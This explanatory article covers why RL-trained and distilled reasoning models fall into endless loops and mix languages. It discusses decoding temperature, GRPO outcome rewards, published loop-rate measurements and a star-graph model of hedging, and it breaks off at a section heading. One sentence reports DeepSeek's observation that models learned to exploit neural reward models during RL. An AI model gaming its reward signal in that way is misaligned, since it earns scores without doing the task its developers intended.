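# Endless loops and language mixing in the reasoning traces of RL-trained models

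## Reasoning traces, outcome rewards and decoding

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought, its reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach prominent in 2024, but OpenAI kept the traces hidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. Some reasoning traces loop until the model reaches its token limit (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and some change language partway through. The model card for *QwQ-32B-Preview*, an experimental reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in November 2024, lists both faults among the model's limitations.

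In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open model, a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and its reasoning trace fell into a loop. In the problem, the letters A to L are randomly grouped into six pairs, each pair is put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model starts sensibly by working out how many pairings there are. It then explains several times, in different words, how a pair becomes a word. It breaks off, restates the question a few times and returns to the pairs. From there it repeats that the word is the sorted pair until it reaches its 30,000-token limit. It never notices that, for the last word to contain G, no pair can consist of two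 letters from H to L.

The change of language can be much milder. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which QwQ-32B-Preview answers a Chinese prompt asking for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The trace begins in Chinese with the conversion formulas, then uses the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about a division by zero. The next line begins in English, and after that phrases like "positive y-axis" keep appearing in otherwise Chinese text. The answer, (3, π/2), is correct. Other traces from the same model switch entirely to English, typically on harder problems where the model has got stuck, and the answer is often still wrong after the switch.

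The OpenThinker trace contains two kinds of repetition. In a semantic loop, the model repeats the same step in different words, and in a verbatim loop it repeats the text word for word. Overthinking is a looser term for continuing to check an answer after checking has stopped improving it. The final answer can still be good, but it takes more computation than necessary. Language mixing is using more than one natural language in a single trace, not counting formulas and code, while language drift is a shift during training toward the language that dominated the model's original data. Verbatim loops do the most obvious damage, because a model that reaches its token limit mid-trace gives no answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ran seven open reasoning models on programming tasks and found a loop in 94% of the responses that used up their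 32,000 tokens while still reasoning.

A looping trace from a reasoning model does not show that reinforcement learning (RL) caused the loop. In RL, a model makes attempts, receives scores and shifts toward whatever scored well. The models that made long traces famous were trained this way, but OpenThinker3-1.5B had no RL and learned by imitating traces from QwQ-32B, an RL-trained model. Much of the published evidence on loops also comes from models trained by imitation. Of the nine reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested, seven had learned from a teacher's traces with no RL of their own. Both of the traces described above also came from greedy decoding, a way of choosing tokens that has a long history of producing repetition. The cause could be RL, the imitation, the base model or the decoding, and only a comparison that varies one of these can tell them apart.

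### How a model chooses the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in the whole text so far, both the prompt and everything it has already written, and gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The program that runs the model picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next step. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches the limit. The procedure does not compare a new paragraph with the one before it, and every token the model writes, including a repeated one, is input to all later steps.

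Dividing the logits by a small $T$ stretches the gaps between them and sharpens the distribution; a large $T$ flattens it. Suppose only three tokens are in play, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 |

The last column gives the entropy of each distribution, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which measures how uncertain the choice of token is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely (1.58 bits for three tokens).

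Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is called temperature 0 because the formula approaches it as $T$ goes to zero. It makes runs nearly reproducible, and Twist and colleagues chose it as a low-variance setting. But greedy decoding treats a top token with probability 0.51 exactly like one with probability 0.99. If a model repeatedly faces the same choice between continuing a loop and leaving it, and each time gives 60% to continuing, sampling at those probabilities would continue the loop ten times in a row in only about 0.6% of runs. Greedy decoding would continue it every time, for as long as that step remained the most probable. The difference between the two methods shrinks as the probability of continuing approaches 1. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out that, within a limited token budget, an escape probability close to zero at each repetition works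 like a lock, whatever the sampler.

Between greedy decoding and sampling from the full distribution lies top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines the nucleus $S_p$ as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen number $p$. Top-p sampling gives every token outside that set a probability of zero and rescales the others:

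$$P_p(y \mid Y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y \mid Y_{<t})}{\sum_{y' \in S_p} P(y' \mid Y_{<t})} \quad \text{for } y \in S_p$$

where $Y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. In the example at temperature 1, with $p = 0.9$, tokens A and B together reach 0.91, so C drops out and the sampler picks A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. At temperature 0.5 and $p = 0.8$, A passes the threshold alone, and the sampler has no choice left to make. At confident steps, then, top-p sampling and greedy decoding come to the same thing.

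### An old fault that came back

Top-p sampling was itself a response to repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) found that training the language models of the time to assign high probability to real text made them good at many tasks. But decoding methods that looked for the most probable output produced text that was bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours the likeliest, had the same problem. Sampling from the whole distribution also worked poorly, because the long tail of improbable tokens was unreliable. Top-p sampling cuts off that tail and samples from the remaining tokens. Other groups changed the training instead, for example with objectives that lower the probability of repeated text.

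Later work tied repetition in a model's output to repetition in its training data. According to Pipis and colleagues, loops became less severe as models grew and instruction data (examples of requests with good responses) improved. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, neither of them a reasoning model, still looped in their tests. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that under default settings Qwen3-4B never looped on prose prompts but did so on about a fifth of prompts for structured output. Severe looping returned with reasoning models. In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, the reasoning versions loop heavily, while their instruction-tuned counterparts barely do. Pipis and colleagues suspect that the content of the traces is responsible, because restating the problem, backtracking and checking all return the text to earlier material, and a model that has learned to do these things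 often has more chances to get stuck repeating them. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions also differ in other ways.

### Rewarding the outcome: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, is the clearest example of what RL does to a reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The company skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model learns to copy good example responses, because it thought human patterns might limit what the model would find for itself. A short template required the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, but did not otherwise restrict what it wrote.

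The reward had two equally weighted parts. An accuracy reward checked the final answer by rule, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program against test cases. A format reward checked that the reasoning stood between its tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models, separate networks that judge quality, because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale RL. This is almost purely outcome-reward training. A trace that was repetitive or half in Chinese would earn the same reward as an elegant one, as long as the tags were in place and the answer was right.

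For each question, the model generated 16 rollouts (complete responses) at temperature 1. Each training step covered 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. DeepSeek limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 after that, up to step 10,400. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer. Both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit.

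The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each rollout against the others for the same question. If the $G$ rollouts in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, with mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all are formatted correctly, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Rare successes on hard questions therefore have the largest effect. If all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing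 from the question. To keep the steps small, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to its recent versions and only loosely close to the base model it had started from.

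An outcome reward gives the whole rollout a single score, so training reinforces every part of a response with a correct final answer equally, whether it is the decisive step of a proof, a sentence that restates the question for the fourth time, or a stray English phrase in a Chinese trace. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, it trained the model on a small set of readable example traces before RL and added a reward for keeping to one language.

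The accuracy reward, by contrast, discourages endless loops. A rollout that loops until it reaches the length limit has no final answer and earns no accuracy reward, so GRPO makes it less likely whenever other rollouts in its group succeed. But GRPO can only penalise loops that appear in the rollouts, which were sampled at temperature 1, and the loops that Pipis and colleagues recorded appear mostly at low temperature. A model could therefore finish training with a tendency to repeat itself that its rollouts seldom exposed, though nobody has shown that this happened to R1-Zero.

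### Learning from a teacher's traces

RL on this scale is expensive, so most small reasoning models are made by distillation. A teacher, usually a large model that has been through RL, writes traces for many problems. A student then learns to give a higher probability to each token in those traces, given the tokens before it. This training uses no reward and doesn't score the student's own output. DeepSeek made small reasoning models from existing Qwen and Llama models this way, with R1 as the teacher. The student picks up the teacher's habits along with its methods, including re-checking and any changes of language in the traces. During training, the text before each new token always comes from the teacher, but in use the student has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes it has made.

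A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop exactly as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more than its teacher, QwQ-32B, so the difference must come from imperfect copying rather than from the teacher's RL. Pipis and colleagues also tested a pair of models that isolates the effect of RL somewhat better. Phi-4-reasoning was trained by distillation, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a short round of RL. The two loop about equally often, but this is only one pair, and more RL might have a different effect. Pipis and colleagues expect that RL can also produce loops, because it resembles training a model on the best of several of its own attempts, and the source of that data still differs from the model learning from it. The evidence points more toward RL as the cause of language mixing. Li and colleagues identify RL as the stage that triggers it, but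 they call this claim preliminary because the RL-trained models they compared had usually been through other training stages as well.

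## How loops are defined and how often models loop

The measured rate of looping depends on how much repetition counts as a loop. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 consecutive tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. The occurrences may overlap and need not be adjacent. When a model repeats a passage $p$ tokens long, the same 30-token sequence recurs every $p$ tokens, so 20 occurrences take up $19p + 30$ tokens. A repeated ten-token sentence therefore meets the rule after 220 tokens, and a repeated 100-token paragraph after 1,930. A passage of more than about 1,600 tokens cannot meet it within their 30,000-token limit, so the rule misses a model that repeats a very long argument.

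### Greedy looping rates on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues applied this rule to nine reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, without a repetition penalty (a setting that lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used). The table shows the share of responses that loop under greedy decoding, first by their own rule and then by a stricter and a looser one. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

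| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 64% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% | – |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% | – |
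| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% | – |

The last column shows why the rule has to be strict. If any ten-token sequence that occurs ten times counts as a loop, QwQ-32B's looping rate rises from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms. One trace repeated the term $(33/(2\sqrt{14}))y$ because the calculation required it. The false alarms also make real differences between models look smaller. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than seven times as often as QwQ-32B by the original rule, but less than twice as often by the looser one.

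Tightening the rule matters less, but it can still change the order of the models. Pipis and colleagues describe the order as unchanged when they vary one threshold at a time, which is true within each family but not always across families. When the rule requires 60 occurrences, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B drops to 22% and falls below OpenThinker3-1.5B. Its loops probably repeat longer passages or start later, which leaves less room for 60 repeats.

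Pipis and colleagues halved the requirement to ten occurrences of a 30-token sequence for instruction-tuned models, which write shorter responses. A stricter requirement therefore does not explain the low rates they found for some of these models. However, some of the models had much less room to repeat themselves. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, for example, had a limit of 3,000 tokens.

The greedy rates are less precise than the number of responses suggests. At temperature 0, the 20 responses to each problem are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to 60 than to 1,200. With 60 independent problems, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B, is far larger than that, but the two-point gap between the Phi-4 models is well within it.

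Despite this noise, larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family, and most models loop more on harder problems. To test the effect of difficulty, Pipis and colleagues took the five easiest and five hardest problems from each of the four 15-problem exams, ranking them by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. Loops are much rarer at that temperature, so the ranking mostly reflects how hard the mathematics is, not how often the model loops. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. Only the Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems, apparently because they often get stuck after finding the answer.

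To test models on more than contest mathematics, Pipis and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They drew four responses per question from the OpenThinker3 and R1-Distill-Qwen families. Again, smaller models looped more, and the OpenThinker3 students looped much more than QwQ-32B.

### LoopBench: tasks chosen to provoke loops

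In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of task on which models loop most and built a benchmark, LoopBench, from them. It has 700 items, 100 for each of seven tasks, all written by GPT-5. Square roots, long division, and roots by Newton's method require long strings of digits. One item asks for 1 ÷ 13,631 to 350 decimal places, with the remainder at every step. The other four tasks are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about circles of people who lie or tell the truth, shortest paths through grids with obstacles, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. A system prompt tells the model to write out every step.

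Duan and colleagues count two kinds of verbatim loop. In a numerical loop, a repeating group of digits continues for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, a sentence or group of sentences recurs more than a fixed number of times. The table gives both rates for some of the models. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty of 1.1, and the commercial ones ran with their providers' default settings.

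| Model | Type | Numerical loop rate | Statement loop rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | base | 20.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | instruction-tuned | 25.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
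| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | API, thinking on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | API, thinking on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | API, thinking on | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |

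Numerical loops occur in every kind of model, but statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. Duan and colleagues found statement loop rates below 3% in every base and instruction-tuned model they tested, and between 4% and 45% in the open reasoning models. The Qwen3 pairs give the most informative comparison because each reasoning model has a base model of the same size from the same series. Qwen3-8B and its base model have similar numerical loop rates, but Qwen3-8B's statement loop rate is six times as high. The tendency to loop on digits therefore seems to be present after pretraining, while most statement loops seem to come from later training.

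These pairs cannot show which stage of the later training is responsible. LoopBench's finding on the effect of RL matches that of Pipis and colleagues. Phi-4-reasoning loops on 41.2% of items, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, its RL-trained version, loops on 41.9%.

Duan and colleagues also ran each of the six commercial services with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the statement loop rate in all six, but the rates stayed low, at most 1.4% without thinking and 4.9% with it. For Gemini and Claude, the difference was two responses in 700. Numerical loops became slightly rarer with thinking on, except for DeepSeek. These models date from 2025, and their successors may loop at different rates.

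LoopBench rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use. Under the same settings, the open reasoning models looped on at most 10% of the 2025 AIME problems and 7.5% of a 200-question sample from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 6.7% of the AIME problems, compared with the 49% that Pipis and colleagues measured under greedy decoding. The two measurements used different temperatures, repetition penalties, problems and definitions of a loop.

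Some of the sample items that Duan and colleagues print are also defective. In one, the task is to find the shortest path from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9) on a four-dimensional grid. Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is an obstacle, except the start and the goal. No path exists, because each move changes the sum by exactly 1, so any path would have to pass through a point with the sum 3, and all of those points are blocked.

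In a second item, 16 logicians stand in a four-by-four grid, each with a hidden number. They all know that every row adds up to 50, and each can see the other numbers in their own row. Each could therefore find their own number by subtraction in the first round, but in the puzzle, they all fail to do so for 35 rounds. A model that keeps retrying such a question may not recognise that the question has no answer, which is a different weakness from getting stuck on a hard but solvable problem.

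The numerical loop rate can count correct answers as loops. Duan and colleagues justify the 500-token cutoff by saying that no item asks for more than 500 digits, but one sample item asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros. A model that writes each digit as a separate token would be counted as looping for giving that answer. If many items share defects like these, LoopBench overstates how often models fail by looping. The contrast between base and reasoning models is more reliable than the absolute rates, because all the models faced the same items.

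### Other detectors and newer models

A program can also look for loops at the end of a response. Twist and colleagues take the last 64 characters of a trace, find the nearest earlier copy and treat the distance between them as the cycle length. They then follow the pattern backwards until it breaks, and count it as a loop if it covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. This method catches long cycles that would never repeat 20 times, but misses loops that the model got out of before the end. It also distinguishes looping from reasoning that is merely long, since it found no loop in 99% of the responses that had more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning and still reached an answer.

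Exact matching misses loops that change slightly with each repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found such loops in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. When asked to list the 88 constellations, Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the four models tested, got the first 47 entries mostly right in one response, then wrote "Volans" for entries 48 to 88. Because the entry number changed on every line, no long sequence of tokens repeated exactly.

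Lazaridis and colleagues therefore use two tests. One checks whether a unit of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. The other checks for four consecutive lines that are identical apart from their numbering. To evaluate the detector, they had people judge 81 outputs without knowing its results. About 88% of the outputs it flagged were loops, and it found about 82% of the loops in the sample.

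The measured rate of looping can depend heavily on the detector. Lazaridis and colleagues ran two detectors on responses to the same 400 prompts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model released in 2026. Their own detector flagged 74 responses, or 18.5%. The other detector, from Liquid AI, a company that builds small models, looks for repeated spans of text. It flagged 181, or 45%. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

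Liquid AI itself reports a looping rate of 22.9% for the same model, under greedy decoding on its own mix of reasoning-heavy prompts, and 10.2% for an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B. It measured both rates before training the models to stop looping. Small models therefore still looped in 2026. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes looping as a common fault of reasoning models and says that supervised fine-tuning does not fix it.

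All these detectors look for repeated wording, so they miss most semantic loops. In runs with longer token limits, Lazaridis and colleagues saw the larger Gemma 4 models generate thousands of tokens repeatedly expressing doubt about the same list and restarting it in different words. The detector did not flag the runs that never started repeating a fixed phrase.

### The dispute about model size

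Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either size or distillation. They cite R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small distilled model that loops on only 15% of LoopBench items. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two groups compared.

Differences in training between model families can outweigh the effect of size. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B loops less than a third as often as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model four times its size. Pooling such models makes an effect of size hard to see, even if one exists within each family. Among the R1-Distill-Qwen models, the looping rate on LoopBench falls with size, from 62% at 7B to 56% at 14B and 50% at 32B. Duan and colleagues found the same order at the two other temperatures they tried, 0.1 and 1.0.

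The Qwen3 models are only partly a counterexample. From 8B to 32B, their statement loops fall from 10.4% to 4.3% while their numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 26.4%, which keeps the total near 30%. AIME problems seldom call for hundreds of digits, so the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted are probably mostly repeated statements, and the two studies agree on those. It is less clear why numerical loops become more common. Larger models may carry a long calculation further before they abbreviate it or give up, which would give digit loops more chances to start. They may also produce more of the correct but repetitive answers that qualify as loops under the 500-token cutoff.

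Twist and colleagues tested the same three Qwen3 models on programming tasks with greedy decoding. The share of responses that used up the token limit while still reasoning fell sharply from 8B to 14B to 32B on every benchmark. Nearly all of these responses contained a loop, though the share is not exactly a looping rate. The drop supports the view that larger models within a family loop less often. Models of similar size can still differ a lot. On simple programming tasks, NVIDIA's 7B OpenReasoning model ran out of tokens 27.7% of the time, while most of the models rarely did.

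Gemma 4 does not fit this pattern. Lazaridis and colleagues ran each of the four models eight times on each of eight list-making prompts at temperature 0.7, both with and without thinking. They limited each run to 1,536 tokens, so they could detect only loops that started early.

| Gemma 4 model | Loops in 64 runs, thinking on | Loops in 64 runs, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 7 |
| E4B | 6 | 8 |
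| 26B | 6 | 4 |
| 31B | 13 | 1 |

The two larger models looped less than the two smaller ones with thinking off, but the largest model looped most with thinking on. A second set of six prompts, run with new random seeds, also showed no clear relationship between model size and looping. From smallest to largest, the models produced 6, 18, 9 and 13 loops in 96 runs. These counts are small and come from few prompts, so a single prompt can strongly affect them. Five of the 31B model's 13 loops came from eight attempts to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, a prompt on which it never looped with thinking off.

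## Why a model prefers the repeating step

OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more than its teacher, QwQ-32B, so it must have learned something wrong. But learning errors could also make a model write false formulas or stop too early, so Pipis and colleagues looked for errors that specifically favour returning to earlier steps. They found two in small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that they trained on a path-finding puzzle.

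*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a language model can fail. In the more familiar one, small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token text contains at least one error about 87% of the time, even though the model has learned every step nearly right. In the other, more basic failure, training never teaches the model a particular step. A program that checks the output and backtracks can repair accumulated errors, but it cannot recover a step the model never learned. Pipis and colleagues' account of looping starts from badly learned steps.

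### Hedging over a hard step

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher usually takes the next logical step but sometimes restates an earlier fact. Restating is easy to imitate because the fact is already in the text. The next logical step depends on the details of the problem, and a weak student may not be able to tell which of several plausible steps fits those details. Training then leads it to give each of them a little probability.

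Proposition 3.1 in the paper by Pipis and colleagues works this out for an extreme case. There are $n$ kinds of context, all equally common in the training data. In context $i$, the teacher takes a hard step $a_i$, which belongs to that context only, with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$ it takes an easy step $a_0$, which is the same in every context. The student cannot distinguish the contexts, so it has to use a single set of probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ for all of them. Its loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's step, and the average over the data is

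$$\ell = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is lowest at

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

A student that does not tell the contexts apart has one distribution for all of them, and it reaches the lowest loss it can by matching how often each step occurs in the data as a whole. The easy step makes up a share $p$ of the data in every context, and therefore $p$ overall. Each hard step makes up $1-p$ of the data in one context out of $n$ and never occurs in the others, so its overall share is $(1-p)/n$.

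Greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever $p$ is larger than $(1-p)/n$, that is, whenever $n > (1-p)/p$. If the teacher goes back 30% of the time, three indistinguishable steps are enough to make the student go back, because each gets 0.7/3, or about 0.23. With only two, each gets 0.35 and the student moves forward, though it picks the wrong step half the time. If the teacher goes back only 10% of the time, the student goes back only when there are at least ten such steps. Looping therefore depends on both how hard the next step is and how often the training traces backtrack. This fits the low looping rates of many instruction-tuned models, whose training data contains less restating and backtracking.

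The idea that models repeat themselves when uncertain is older than reasoning models. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) described repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as fallbacks that models use when uncertain. They found that as uncertainty grows within a single response, models shift from hallucination to degenerate text and then to repetition. Proposition 3.1 suggests one reason for the last shift. When a model is uncertain how to go on, the probability of going on is split among many options, while the probability of going back stays undivided.

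### The star graph

Overusing an easy step causes a loop only if that step leads back to the same choice. To test the whole process, Pipis and colleagues adapted a puzzle from Bachmann and Nagarajan. The puzzle uses a star graph, in which several separate branches lead out from a central node, the root. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order and names a start and a goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. The node labels change between graphs, so memorising paths does not help.

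After the first step, the path is trivial to follow, because each node on a branch has only one way forward and the model can find it by looking up the current node in the list of edges. At the root, the model has to choose the branch that ends at the goal, which it could do by tracing the path backward from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learn the lookup rule early, because training always shows them the correct path so far. After that, only the first step still trains them to plan. According to *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), the remaining task is then as hard as parity, the problem of telling whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers believe that standard gradient-based training cannot learn parity efficiently. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models ended up choosing a branch at random, although they were large enough to represent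 the correct rule.

Pipis and colleagues made the training examples more like reasoning traces by adding a separate start node before the root and replacing the direct path with a random walk. At every node, the walk moves one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and resets to the start with probability 0.3. Their main graph has five branches, each four edges long. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would reach the goal in five moves under greedy decoding, because moving forward is always the more probable step.

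By Proposition 3.1, a student that cannot tell the five branches apart, and whose choice depends only on the current node, divides the 0.7 probability of moving forward equally among them. Each branch gets 0.14, and the reset keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding moves from the start node to the root, since 0.7 is more than 0.3, but resets at the root, since 0.3 is more than 0.14. The student therefore alternates between the two nodes forever, although it gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7 at both.

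Setting the temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the choice at the root. Its figures are calculated for idealised students rather than measured.

| Temperature | Hedging student: reset | Hedging student: correct branch | Perfect student: reset | Perfect student: correct branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
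| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Lowering the temperature helps the perfect student but harms the hedging one. At a temperature of 0.2, the hedging student resets about nine times on average before it enters a branch; at 1, it usually enters one on its first visit to the root. The five branches remain equally likely at every temperature, however, so a higher temperature reduces looping but four out of five choices are still wrong. Ivgi and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff in language models, where random sampling reduced repetition but increased hallucinations.

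### What the trained Transformer did

Pipis and colleagues then trained a real Transformer, with 12 layers and about 85 million parameters, on two million of these walks. On new graphs with five branches, its greedy walks reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. The results here come from an October 2026 revision, for which the researchers retrained their synthetic models because a padding error had affected the earlier runs.

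At temperature 0.2, the model reset (went back from the root to the start) 6.16 times per walk on average, and 19.83% of the walks reached the goal. That accuracy matches random guessing, as the idealised student predicts, but the idealised student also predicts more resets, about nine per walk. A Transformer's choice depends on the whole walk so far, not just on the current node. In this experiment, the probability of a reset generally fell with repeated visits to the root, so the model became more likely to enter a branch.

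The training walks in this version never enter a wrong branch, so the model gets no examples of recovering from one. Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks with some exploration. At the root, these walks take the correct branch with probability 0.5, take one of the four wrong branches with a total probability of 0.2, and reset with probability 0.3. If they reach a wrong leaf, they go back to the start. A student that cannot distinguish the branches still gives each one a probability of 0.14, but it now has many chances to find the right one.

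Even at temperature 1, the trained model's walks in this version were 2.74 times as long as a perfect student's. In the uncorrected runs, the ratio was above four. By calculation, a student that guessed afresh at every visit to the root would need walks about 3.6 times as long as the perfect student's. The Transformer does somewhat better, perhaps because it can use the record of which branches have already led to a wrong leaf. Its walks are still far too long, and a high temperature cannot correct that because the model gives the correct branch too little probability.

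The difficulty of the root can also come from the size of the model. When the branches are only two edges long, the 12-layer model learns to choose the right one almost perfectly, and it does not loop under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues trained two smaller models on the same task:

| Layers | Parameters | Returns from root to start per greedy walk | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85 million | 0 | near 100% |
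| 2 | 14.2 million | 10.35 | 27.6% |
| 1 | 7.1 million | 52.96 | 5.55% |

The graphs and the teacher were the same for all three models, so the smaller ones loop because they could not learn the choice at the root. This is the best evidence in the graph experiments that small reasoning models loop more because they find more steps hard to learn. The one-layer model is weaker evidence than the two-layer one because at higher temperatures it also often writes edges that do not exist in the graph, and its accuracy never reaches the 20% expected from guessing.

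The small models also reset more often than hedging alone would predict. Proposition 3.1 gives the reset a probability of exactly 0.3. The actual probability at the root, averaged with equal weight for each greedy walk, was 0.53 for the one-layer model, 0.36 for the two-layer model and 0.29 for the 12-layer model. The 12-layer model also reset too often after 1% of its training steps on five-branch graphs, with an average of 0.37. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks first learn what is both common and simple, such as the jump back to the start. A student that is too small or has trained too briefly would then reset even more often than its inability to choose a branch requires.

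### Mistakes that persist between visits

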